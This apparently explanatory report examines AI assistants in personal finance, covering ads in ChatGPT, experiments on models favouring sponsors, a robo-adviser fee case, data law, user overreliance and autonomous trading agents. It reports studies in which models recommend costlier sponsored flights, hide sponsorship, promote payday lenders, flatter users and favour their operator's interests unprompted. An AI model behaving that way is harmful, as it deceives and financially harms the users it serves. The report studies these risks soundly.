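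When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their finance features, neither announced a loan or fund of its own. The nearest product they sell is the subscription to the assistant. OpenAI's sample savings plan includes checking what the user pays for streaming, apps, news, fitness and cloud storage. It doesn't mention ChatGPT, although only Pro subscribers could use the feature at the time. The omission is trivial and probably innocent, but a human adviser who reviewed a client's bills and left out their own fee would look careless.

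OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, according to Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* Optimising for time spent could conflict with good financial advice, which is often brief. Dana might need one conversation about what to sell and then have no reason to look at her shares for six months. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) recommends keeping measures of engagement separate from the objectives of financial advice. A user would struggle to tell whether a company had done so, because an offer of further help can both benefit the client and increase engagement.

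### Ads in conversations about money

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. It promised to separate ads from answers, prevent ads from influencing answers, and let users turn off personalised ads, according to the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

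OpenAI also promised at first to keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations involving financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow approved American advertisers to promote services such as credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, insurance, brokerages and financial planning. OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and alternative investments such as bullion, and keeps ads out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship.

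That last protection might not help Dana. She has lost her job, but she has $240,000, so a question about raising $40,000 could look like ordinary planning. OpenAI says a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out ads. A loan advertiser could reach her while she is deciding whether to borrow.

OpenAI first offered the Finances feature only on plans without ads. Its help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now also lists US users on the Free and Go plans as eligible, so the same person may be able to link a bank account and see ads. Advertisers receive no chats or memories, according to AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. This protects Dana's privacy from advertisers, but OpenAI still has a conflict of interest, because a company can earn more by using what it knows about her to choose the ads itself.

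Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads and of product placements that users hadn't asked for. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram. It promised to exclude topics such as health, religion and politics, but did not list money. The announcement came eleven months before Muse launched with links to bank accounts, so it doesn't establish how Meta treats bank account data.

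### What models do with a sponsor's interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 models would favour a sponsor if a company asked them to. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require it to favour certain airlines. The user could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

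In a second test, the user asked for a particular flight with another airline, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The researchers instructed the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

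| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Hid the sponsorship of an alternative it raised | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the payday lenders, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. A model that resists one kind of conflict of interest may therefore still mishandle another. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, so a user who checked the facts would have found nothing wrong. Telling the model to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but it often pushed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini above 90%.

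*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time when one AI judge scored the replies and 71% when another scored the same replies, so the exact rates are unreliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, according to a keyword search that also counts warnings against such loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish this.

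They also found that users could defend themselves by asking for a neutral table of every flight and then for the cheapest acceptable one. This cut the sponsored share from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. When flights differ mainly in price, that request leaves the assistant little choice about which to recommend. But which fund or loan is cheapest may depend on how long the client keeps it, and a comparison table can't help with products the assistant leaves out.

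People also follow biased investment advice from chatbots. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds. The funds tracked the same index and each was cheaper on one of two fees, but for any given contribution, one was cheaper overall (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund had significantly less effect.

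Labels made little difference in a larger experiment on shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot told to persuade them, 61.2% did. When the researchers added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and participants rarely identified which titles it had promoted. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so the experiment measured whether the chatbot could steer people's choices, not whether doing so harmed them.

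In all these experiments the researchers wrote the sponsor's instructions, and OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. But a model might favour its operator without being instructed to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise an invented company on whether to cut spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. When profits were about to fall short, the models raised their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget if they reported to the chief executive and by 4.3% if they reported to an outside auditor. That gap is small and might be due to chance, and three of the models showed no significant increase. A follow-up with four models gave clearer evidence. The threat to the bonus raised the recommended cut by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor, and by 4.2% when it belonged to another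 executive.

A sponsor could also benefit from which questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with simulated shoppers, so it can't establish how real people would respond. In Dana's case, an assistant that asked how she felt about risk, but not when she needed the money, could make a volatile fund seem suitable without telling her anything untrue.

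### Schwab's robo-adviser

Automated advice has already led to one large conflict-of-interest case. In 2022 three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over their robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. That was about $52 million in repaid profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

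Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser. Instead it moved the cash in clients' portfolios to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018 it told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash. Its own analysis had found that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

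Those shares of the $200,000 that Dana doesn't need this year would be $12,000 and $58,800. If the bank earned two percentage points more than it paid her, it would make $1,176 a year on the larger sum without sending her a bill. She couldn't detect the conflict from the recommendation alone, because holding some cash is sensible for someone without a salary. She would have to ask what interest the cash earned and what it could earn elsewhere.

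The SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose how it set the allocations, not with holding too much cash. It could bring this charge because the subsidiaries were registered investment advisers and had made specific written claims. It could also compare those claims with Schwab's internal analysis. With a general-purpose assistant, there may be no equivalent document if the preference for a product comes from training or a short instruction in a prompt.

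### Why memory raises the stakes

Search advertisers typically use a person's query to learn what they want. An assistant with access to Dana's accounts and notes could see that her salary has stopped, that she has $15,000 in cash, and that she has begun to ask about loans, perhaps before any lender knows. The assistant needs these facts to advise her well, but they are just as useful for selling to her. Her fear of running out of money could make an expensive annuity easier to sell, and her old remark about liking risk could do the same for a speculative fund.

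Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended a sponsored flight far more often to wealthier users. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate from 10–15% to around 90%, while raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% barely changed it. An assistant shouldn't recommend paying double for a comparable flight just because overpaying hurts a richer traveller less. With access to Dana's linked accounts, an assistant would know that Dana, too, could afford the worse deal.

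Personalised steering would also be harder to prove. Economists could detect bias among brokers because many clients had bought near-identical bonds at different prices. If an assistant writes an answer only for Dana, from notes nobody else has, an investigator would need to rerun the question with the commercial interest removed.

### Legal limits on using financial data

American law restricts sharing financial data more than using it. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a financial institution must explain its privacy practices and generally let customers opt out before it gives their non-public information to unaffiliated companies. The many exceptions include transfers the customer has agreed to. The Act covers businesses significantly engaged in financial activities, which include financial advice, so it could apply to an AI company with a finance feature. Even then, the company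 probably wouldn't have to offer an opt-out if it used Dana's balance to choose an ad but didn't pass the balance to anyone.

A newer federal rule would have gone much further. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives people a right to their own financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement it. Companies that collected bank data with a customer's permission could have used it only as reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data would not have qualified. Permission would have lapsed after a year unless the customer renewed it.

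Banks immediately challenged the rule in court, arguing among other things that it exceeded the bureau's authority. Under new leadership, the bureau then turned against the rule and began to reconsider it in August 2025. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it. The rule also had a gap for assistants, because it applied only to data from banks and other financial providers. It would have covered Dana's balance but not what she had typed about her attitude to risk.

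The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and bars it from later processing the data in a way that is incompatible with them. Under these rules, if an assistant saved Dana's worries to help her plan, its maker would find it hard to justify using them to sell her a loan. She could also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company would have to stop. Under EU payments law, a firm licensed to read bank accounts may use the data only for the service the customer explicitly requested. But the GDPR lets a company name advertising as a purpose from the start and ask for consent, which many people give without reading what they are agreeing to. Dana is American, so she would ordinarily have none of these rights.

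### Information fiduciaries

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should owe users loyalty in how they use their data. Doctors and lawyers owe clients loyalty partly because clients have to reveal private facts and can't easily judge how the professional uses them. Balkin called online companies that invite the same trust "information fiduciaries". They could still earn money from advertising, but they could not use people's data against them. Under his proposal, an AI company could owe Dana loyalty in how it used the financial details its assistant remembered, even if the assistant's answers never counted as investment advice.

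Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting their data, because its directors also owe duties to shareholders. They feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would do little except delay structural reforms, such as limits on the business model. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises Andrew Tuch's 2021 reply that fiduciary law routinely governs people who serve more than one principal, and that the objection confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers.

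The Schwab case partly supports both sides. As Tuch's argument would predict, Schwab's advisory subsidiaries owed clients a fiduciary duty that the SEC could enforce, even though Schwab has shareholders. Yet the duty didn't stop the company from building a service whose income depended on clients' idle cash. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore strongest against a free assistant funded by advertising. It is weaker against one funded only by subscriptions, although its maker still gains if people keep paying for answers they merely enjoy.

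### The SEC's abandoned rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account and, if so, whether it put them ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosure would not have been enough, because the SEC doubted that investors could give informed consent to conflicts in complex models that interact with many people at once.

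Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal. The industry mainly objected that the proposal was too broad, since its definition of covered technology could include an ordinary spreadsheet. Critics also argued that Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty already dealt with harmful conflicts. They said that abandoning disclosure broke with the basic approach of American securities law, and that the cost of testing every tool would lead firms to withdraw useful ones. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

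The complaint about spreadsheets was a fair criticism of the rule's drafting. Experiments published since then make the SEC's distrust of disclosure look better founded, particularly the one in which people followed a bank's chatbot towards the worse fund despite knowing of the bank's interest. But the rule would have applied only to brokers and advisers registered, or required to register, with the SEC. Even if the commission had adopted it, a company outside that group could still have had its general-purpose assistant give Dana a sponsored answer.

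## When users rely on the advice too much or too little

A sponsored or mistaken answer can cost Dana money, and a good one can help her, but only if she acts on it. Overreliance means following advice more than its accuracy warrants, so measuring it requires knowing how far a person moves towards the advice and how accurate the advice was.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists usually measure the movement as the weight on advice:

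weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Dana plans to keep 90% of her $240,000 in shares. Her assistant recommends 50%, and she settles on 60%. Her weight on the advice is

(60 − 90) / (50 − 90) = −30 / −40 = 0.75

She has moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (she ignored it) to 1 (she adopted it in full).

Whether a weight of 0.75 is too high or too low depends on the advice. If 50% in shares suits Dana, moving most of the way there protects her. A 30% fall in share prices would cost her $64,800 with 90% in shares, $43,200 with 60% and $36,000 with 50%, so her only mistake was not moving all the way to 50%. But if another client with the same savings sensibly plans to hold 50%, and an assistant working from an outdated note recommends 90%, the same weight takes that client to 80%. The same fall then costs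 $57,600 instead of $36,000.

When a question has a right answer, the best weight depends on how large each side's errors usually are. If the errors are independent and neither side leans consistently in one direction, the formula is

best weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (advice error)²)

If Dana's estimates typically miss by 20 percentage points and the assistant's by 10, the best weight for her to give the assistant's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. If those error sizes are reversed, the best weight is 0.2. This calculation assumes that neither source is biased in one direction and that their errors are independent. Both assumptions can easily fail, since a sponsored recommendation leans consistently one way and an assistant that repeats Dana's opinion shares her error.

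The measure also fails when the assistant agrees with the client. If Dana's assistant reads her old note about liking risk and endorses 90%, the denominator is zero. She may become more confident in a bad plan, but an experiment that records only how much clients change their plans would miss this.

### Why trust can lead clients to take more risk

In *Money Doctors* (2015), the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny ask why people pay investment managers whose results trail the market after fees. Their answer is that a trusted manager makes clients less anxious about taking risk, much as a trusted doctor makes patients less anxious about treatment. In a simplified version of their model, the share of savings that a client puts into risky investments is

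x = (R − f) / (aσ²)

where R is the expected return above that of cash, f is the manager's fee, σ² measures how much returns vary, and a is the client's anxiety about risk, which trust reduces. Suppose R is 5% and σ is 20%. With a trusted manager who charges 1%, and an anxiety of 2, the client invests 0.04 / (2 × 0.04) = 50%. With a free manager whom the client trusts half as much, anxiety is 4 and the client invests 0.05 / (4 × 0.04) = 31%. The client still prefers the manager who charges, although neither has any skill at picking investments.

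Trust can benefit a nervous saver who would otherwise keep everything in cash. But the model also predicts that managers will often pander to clients' mistaken beliefs about investments, because that earns more than correcting them. An AI assistant costs little, so trust's effect on fees may matter less than its effect on risk. Dana already has too much in shares, and an assistant that makes her feel comfortable could lead her to keep it there.

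### How far people follow a model's advice

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. The participants all belonged to workplace pensions in which members choose their own investments, and they could earn a performance-based bonus. After making a first choice, each person saw one of two fixed recommendations, an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, and could then revise their choice. They knew the recommendation came from an AI system, but not which one.

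Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, making about half of the suggested change. Because the researchers had assigned the recommendations at random, they could also estimate that 37% of the difference between two recommendations remained in people's final choices. At that rate, if one assistant recommended 50% in shares and another recommended 90%, clients like Dana would end up about 15 percentage points apart on average, or roughly $35,500.

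In spring 2024, Choi and colleagues ran an experiment that gave people a recommended portfolio from a fixed table, which took no account of the individual. People did not follow the advice blindly, but they also did not follow it most closely when they had most to gain. Those whose own portfolios were less efficient than the recommendation revised them more, yet ended up no closer to it. Those who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better in every respect followed the advice less. The advice changed how much risk people took, but made no detectable difference to their return per unit of risk.

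A conversation may have more influence than a table. In the experiment in which a chatbot promoted one of two index funds, Greubel and colleagues also paid people to act as advisers. When both promoted the better fund, the bank's chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 percentage points more than these advisers did. When both promoted the worse fund, it lowered the share by 13.6 points more. Professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but did not match it. The chatbot's messages were longer, and GPT-5 mini rated them as more persuasive, which statistically accounted for much of the chatbot's greater influence. But GPT-5 mini had also written those messages, so it may have favoured its own style.

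### Whether people notice errors

The chatbot influenced investors at least as much when it promoted the worse fund as when it promoted the better one, which suggests that they couldn't tell good advice from bad. They could have checked its advice by adding each fund's percentage fee to its commission as a percentage of the contribution. That sum always identified the better fund, but many people evidently didn't calculate it, perhaps because they didn't think to.

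The most direct test of whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser comes from outside finance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one.

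| | Persuaded by an assistant with a perfect record | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the right answer | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback learned which assistant to trust, but those who didn't found the two about equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the assistants at first, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The questions were deliberately difficult, and students in an earlier trial answered only 47% correctly, so reliance would probably be lower on subjects that people know well.

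Investors seldom get clear feedback on the advice they follow. Suppose an assistant wrongly advises Dana to delay selling the $25,000 of shares she needs for her bills. If share prices then rise by 20%, she ends up $5,000 better off and the advice looks good. If she sells early on good advice and prices rise, she may conclude that the assistant cost her money. Budgeting mistakes are easier to see, because if the assistant overstates her savings, she will find less in her account next month than it predicted.

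*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* tested how people judge an adviser that has misunderstood them. Participants played investors described in short profiles, told a chatbot their preferences, and discussed four shares with it. They then ranked the shares, and the researchers scored each ranking against an expert's, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

The average score was 0.11 with a chatbot that had no information about the investor, 0.48 with a personalised one that had correctly recorded most of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 with a personalised one that had recorded them badly. Yet participants gave the generic and personalised chatbots the same average competence rating, 5.69 out of 7, and nearly identical ratings for how content they felt relying on them. Only 29 people took part in this comparison, so a modest difference in trust could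 have gone undetected. The chatbot also ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

### What makes an assistant seem trustworthy

The same study also compared a cheerful, outgoing chatbot with a careful, analytical one. Participants said they were more willing to use the cheerful one, but those who used it ranked the shares less accurately (0.12, compared with 0.26). The cheerful chatbot emphasised the good points of an investment and overlooked serious drawbacks. This sample was also small, at 31 people.

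Agreeing with users seems to have a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people discussing personal conflicts trusted a sycophantic model more than one that challenged them, and were more willing to use it again. Jones and colleagues found that, of the strategies their assistants used, flattery was most strongly associated with success. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were best at resisting persuasion.

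Greater trust doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisers. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did in 47%. The more an adviser seemed to agree, the less manipulative people thought it was. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

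One explanation is that ChatGPT mostly endorsed what people already intended. When the researchers gave the decision directly to the model, it donated the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But in the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. An agreeable assistant could therefore leave Dana's plan unchanged and still gain her trust.

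Writing style also affects how people judge financial advice. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults advice on eight financial decisions. They kept the facts and recommendation the same but wrote each piece in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. They also varied the source label, which was sometimes missing or false. Style affected judgments more broadly than labels did, and people liked the planner's style best even without a label. Trust was the strongest predictor of whether they said they would feel comfortable following the advice. The study measured stated intentions, and people who rate the same advice several times in one sitting tend to give matching ratings. But the result suggests that an assistant could gain some of a planner's credibility by writing like one, whatever the quality of its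 advice.

### Whether warnings and explanations help

Explanations may not correct how much users rely on advice, because they can make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. In the Korean pension experiment, a short rationale made no detectable difference.

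Telling people about a commercial interest did little to protect them from the bank's chatbot or from the one that promoted sponsored e-books. Neither experiment tested the standard disclaimer that an assistant is no replacement for a professional. But that disclaimer gives users even less information than those disclosures did, because it is the same on every answer and doesn't help Dana identify the answer that relies on an outdated note.

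A general warning would harm some users even if people heeded it. Suppose it halved the weight that everyone put on advice, from 0.75 to 0.375. The client whom the assistant wrongly told to hold 90% in shares would hold 65% instead of 80%, and would lose $10,800 less if shares fell 30%. Dana, who received good advice, would hold 75% instead of 60% and lose $10,800 more. Such a warning is worthwhile only if bad advice is more common than good advice, or if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

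Sources and feedback look more promising because they help people tell good answers from bad. For Dana, the assistant could cite its own dated note: "This assumes you still like high risk, as you said in 2024 while you had a salary." She could then see that the note was out of date. The assistant could also give her some feedback before she acted by showing how much money she would have lost by following its advice in a past market fall. Nobody has established how well either would work over years of use.

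### What British consumers say

The Mills Review commissioned an online survey of 5,026 British adults with everyday bank accounts, which the research company Yonder conducted in April 2026. Citing the review, PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of British consumers trust ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. This closely follows Mills's own summary in the review, which put the figure at around 26%. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which sets out the survey questions, supports a weaker claim.

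| Common description | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter trust chatbots for financial advice | Whether tools like ChatGPT "provide reliable financial information or advice" | 26% reliable, 36% unreliable |
| One in five are open to AI making decisions for them | Whether they would use AI that acts alone within instructions or goals they had set | 4% definitely, 16% probably, 68% would not |
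| A quarter of people who use AI for money tasks upload personal data | How they use AI for these tasks | 24% upload data or documents such as bank statements |
| One in eight would give AI real-time access to their finances | Whether they would be willing to do so | 13% yes, 70% no, 17% don't know |

Among people who already use AI for money matters, 57% called it a reliable source of financial information or advice. The question covered both information and advice, so a person who trusts ChatGPT to explain how a pension works could answer "reliable" without intending to let it choose investments. A separate question asked how much people trusted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to provide accurate information, and only 19% said "completely" or "a lot".

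Only about 15% of respondents used AI for tasks such as budgeting or reviewing investments, and 24% of those users uploaded data, or about 4% of all adults surveyed. Among respondents who used AI while shopping for a financial product, 20% uploaded data.

The survey asked British adults what they could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose tool for advice about investment options. 40% correctly answered that neither a formal complaint nor the Financial Ombudsman Service was available, 39% didn't know, and 21% chose at least one of those two routes. It would therefore also be wrong to report that more than a quarter of British adults think they are protected. Among people who use AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly chose one or both routes, about twice the share among the public. In eight focus groups that the FCA ran in March, many participants assumed that safeguards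 were already in place.

Most people who use AI to choose financial products say they check its answers. Among those who used it for investments, 78% said they had compared its advice with other information, and 18% said they had followed its suggestion. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some may have done both. These figures are also self-reported. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, where researchers could observe the choices, many people followed a chatbot's advice and chose the worse fund.

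### A suspected loop between memory and trust

Memory could make overreliance worse over time. Suppose Dana's assistant remembers her plans and gives answers that fit her better than a stranger's would. She comes to trust it and stops checking what it has stored. Its note that her former employer's shares are safe then goes uncorrected and affects each later answer. This sequence is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and no long-term study has followed the same users through all four.

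| Link | Evidence so far | What a long-term study would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory improves the fit of advice | Moderate: in short experiments, correct preferences helped and wrong ones did harm | Whether the fit improves or declines as notes accumulate and age |
| Better fit raises trust | Weak: people trusted a personalised adviser no more than a generic one | Whether years of relevant answers build trust |
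| Trust reduces checking | Indirect: trust goes with an intention to follow advice, but most users say they compare sources | How often people check as they grow used to an assistant |
| Unchecked errors stay in memory | Good for software: agents save doubtful claims and use them in later sessions | How often real users find and correct a wrong note |

The second link is the weakest. In these experiments, agreement and a pleasant manner raise trust, and an assistant can offer both without fitting its advice to the client. The loop could still start, but through memory-induced sycophancy rather than good personalisation. The survey gives the third link some support. Regular users who trust AI not to mislead them and to admit what it doesn't know were more than twice as likely as more critical users to think they could complain if its advice went wrong (39% compared with 18%). The survey can't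 show whether trust made them less careful or whether careless people trust more readily.

The loop could also end on its own. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues quickly stopped relying on a bad assistant once they saw its errors, and one obvious mistake about a bank balance might prompt Dana to check the assistant's saved memories. If those memories are accurate, checking them less often does no harm and saves her time.

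### Losing the skill to judge advice

People can't check advice that they no longer understand. In the British survey, 57% of respondents were highly concerned that AI could leave them unable to make financial decisions unaided. If the AI only made suggestions, more respondents expected to become more knowledgeable about their finances than less knowledgeable, by 21 percentage points. If it acted on its own, more expected to become less knowledgeable, by 8 points. These are predictions, and confirming them would require a study that tested people's financial knowledge over several years.

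Some loss of skill would be harmless. Someone whose pension is in a cheap target-date fund doesn't need to know how to rebalance it. Losing skill is more dangerous with an assistant, because Dana still has to recognise when its information about her is wrong. She needs to understand that money she must spend within a year shouldn't be in shares, even if she can't calculate the best mix of shares and cash.

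### The cost of too little reliance

Without an assistant, many people would get no financial advice. According to Mills, British consumers hold about £300 billion in low-interest accounts. An extra percentage point of interest would earn them £3 billion a year. Some have good reasons to leave the money there, but many have probably never compared rates.

A growing number of consumers use and trust language models for financial advice, according to *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, Citizens Advice's response to the Mills Review. The charity, which helps people with debt, sees possible benefits where the advice is accurate but finds that it lacks nuance.

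In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, nearly everyone built up savings and owned diversified funds, which suggests that the benefits of the advice could be large. But the simulations assume that people follow the advice exactly, every year. If people moved only about halfway toward the advice, as those who revised their portfolios did in Korea, the gains would probably be smaller. MIT Sloan quotes Choukhmane as saying "we know very little" about whether Americans act on the advice they get from AI.

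People don't always take good advice. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) describes a large German brokerage's offer of unbiased advice to about 8,000 customers. Only about 5% accepted the offer, and they hardly followed the advice. The customers who most needed advice were the least likely to accept.

AI could repeat this pattern. In the British survey, 24% said that nothing would make them more likely to use AI for their finances, and these people tended to be older and poorer. Only 25% of people with incomes below £15,000 would use a tool that reviewed their finances and made suggestions, compared with 48% of those on £100,000 or more. But 46% of people the survey classed as financially vulnerable would use one, well above the average of 36%, even though some of them are among the least able to absorb a mistake.

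## Duties when the assistant can act on its own

An assistant authorized to trade or make payments can act on its own bad advice before the customer has read it. Several American brokerages, including Robinhood and Public, now let customers give an assistant standing permission to act within set limits without asking each time. This permission can last for years, so someone has to notice if the customer's circumstances change.

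### From operator to observer

Mills uses a scale of five roles, based on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, to describe how an assistant moves from suggesting to acting. Each role is named for the user's part, so when the user is a "consultant", the AI leads and consults the user. The last column places current services on the scale.

| User's role | What the AI does | Mills's example | Current services |
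|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a product's terms | ChatGPT Finances, when the user asks about a bill |
| Collaborator | Plans with the user | Compares savings products as the user refines the search | ChatGPT Finances, when they build a budget together |
| Consultant | Leads and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching products | ChatGPT Finances, when it recommends a course of action |
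| Approver | Prepares an action for the user to authorise | Prepares a transfer | Robinhood's agents with approvals on; Meta's Muse, for purchases |
| Observer | Acts within limits set in advance while the user monitors | Carries out approved actions and logs them | Public's agents; Robinhood's agents with approvals off |

ChatGPT Finances goes no further than the third role. It can't trade, pay bills, change retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes. But OpenAI applies these limits only to Finances, and a user can connect ChatGPT to a broker separately. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives instructions for linking ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to a Robinhood account. The same assistant could therefore advise Dana in one chat and trade for her in another.

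Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May, offering a separate trading account and a virtual credit card for them to use. An agent can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts but trade only in the separate one. Customers must either approve each card purchase or set a monthly limit, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents that run inside its own app. The customer approves each trade by default but can turn approvals off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood announced only that the agents were coming soon to eligible American customers. Its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still lists a feature called Loops as coming soon. Loops will let an agent repeat a standing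 instruction around the clock.

More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for outside agents. Robinhood reports that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but most are presumably requests for data.

*Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management* (Dharap, 2026) reports that Public began releasing its agents on 31 March. A customer describes a plan in ordinary words and confirms it once. The agent can then trade shares, options and cryptocurrency, or move money between the customer's Public accounts, according to Public's *Agents*. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the agent keeps running until the customer or Public stops it, and the customer gets no alert before each transaction. The customer is notified afterwards.

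A Robinhood customer who turns off one setting becomes an observer instead of an approver, even though the software is the same. According to law firm TLT's summary, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills thought Britain's rules on senior managers' personal accountability would work for the first three roles, but that in the last two the regulator might struggle to identify who was responsible for a bad outcome.

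### A permission that outlasts the salary

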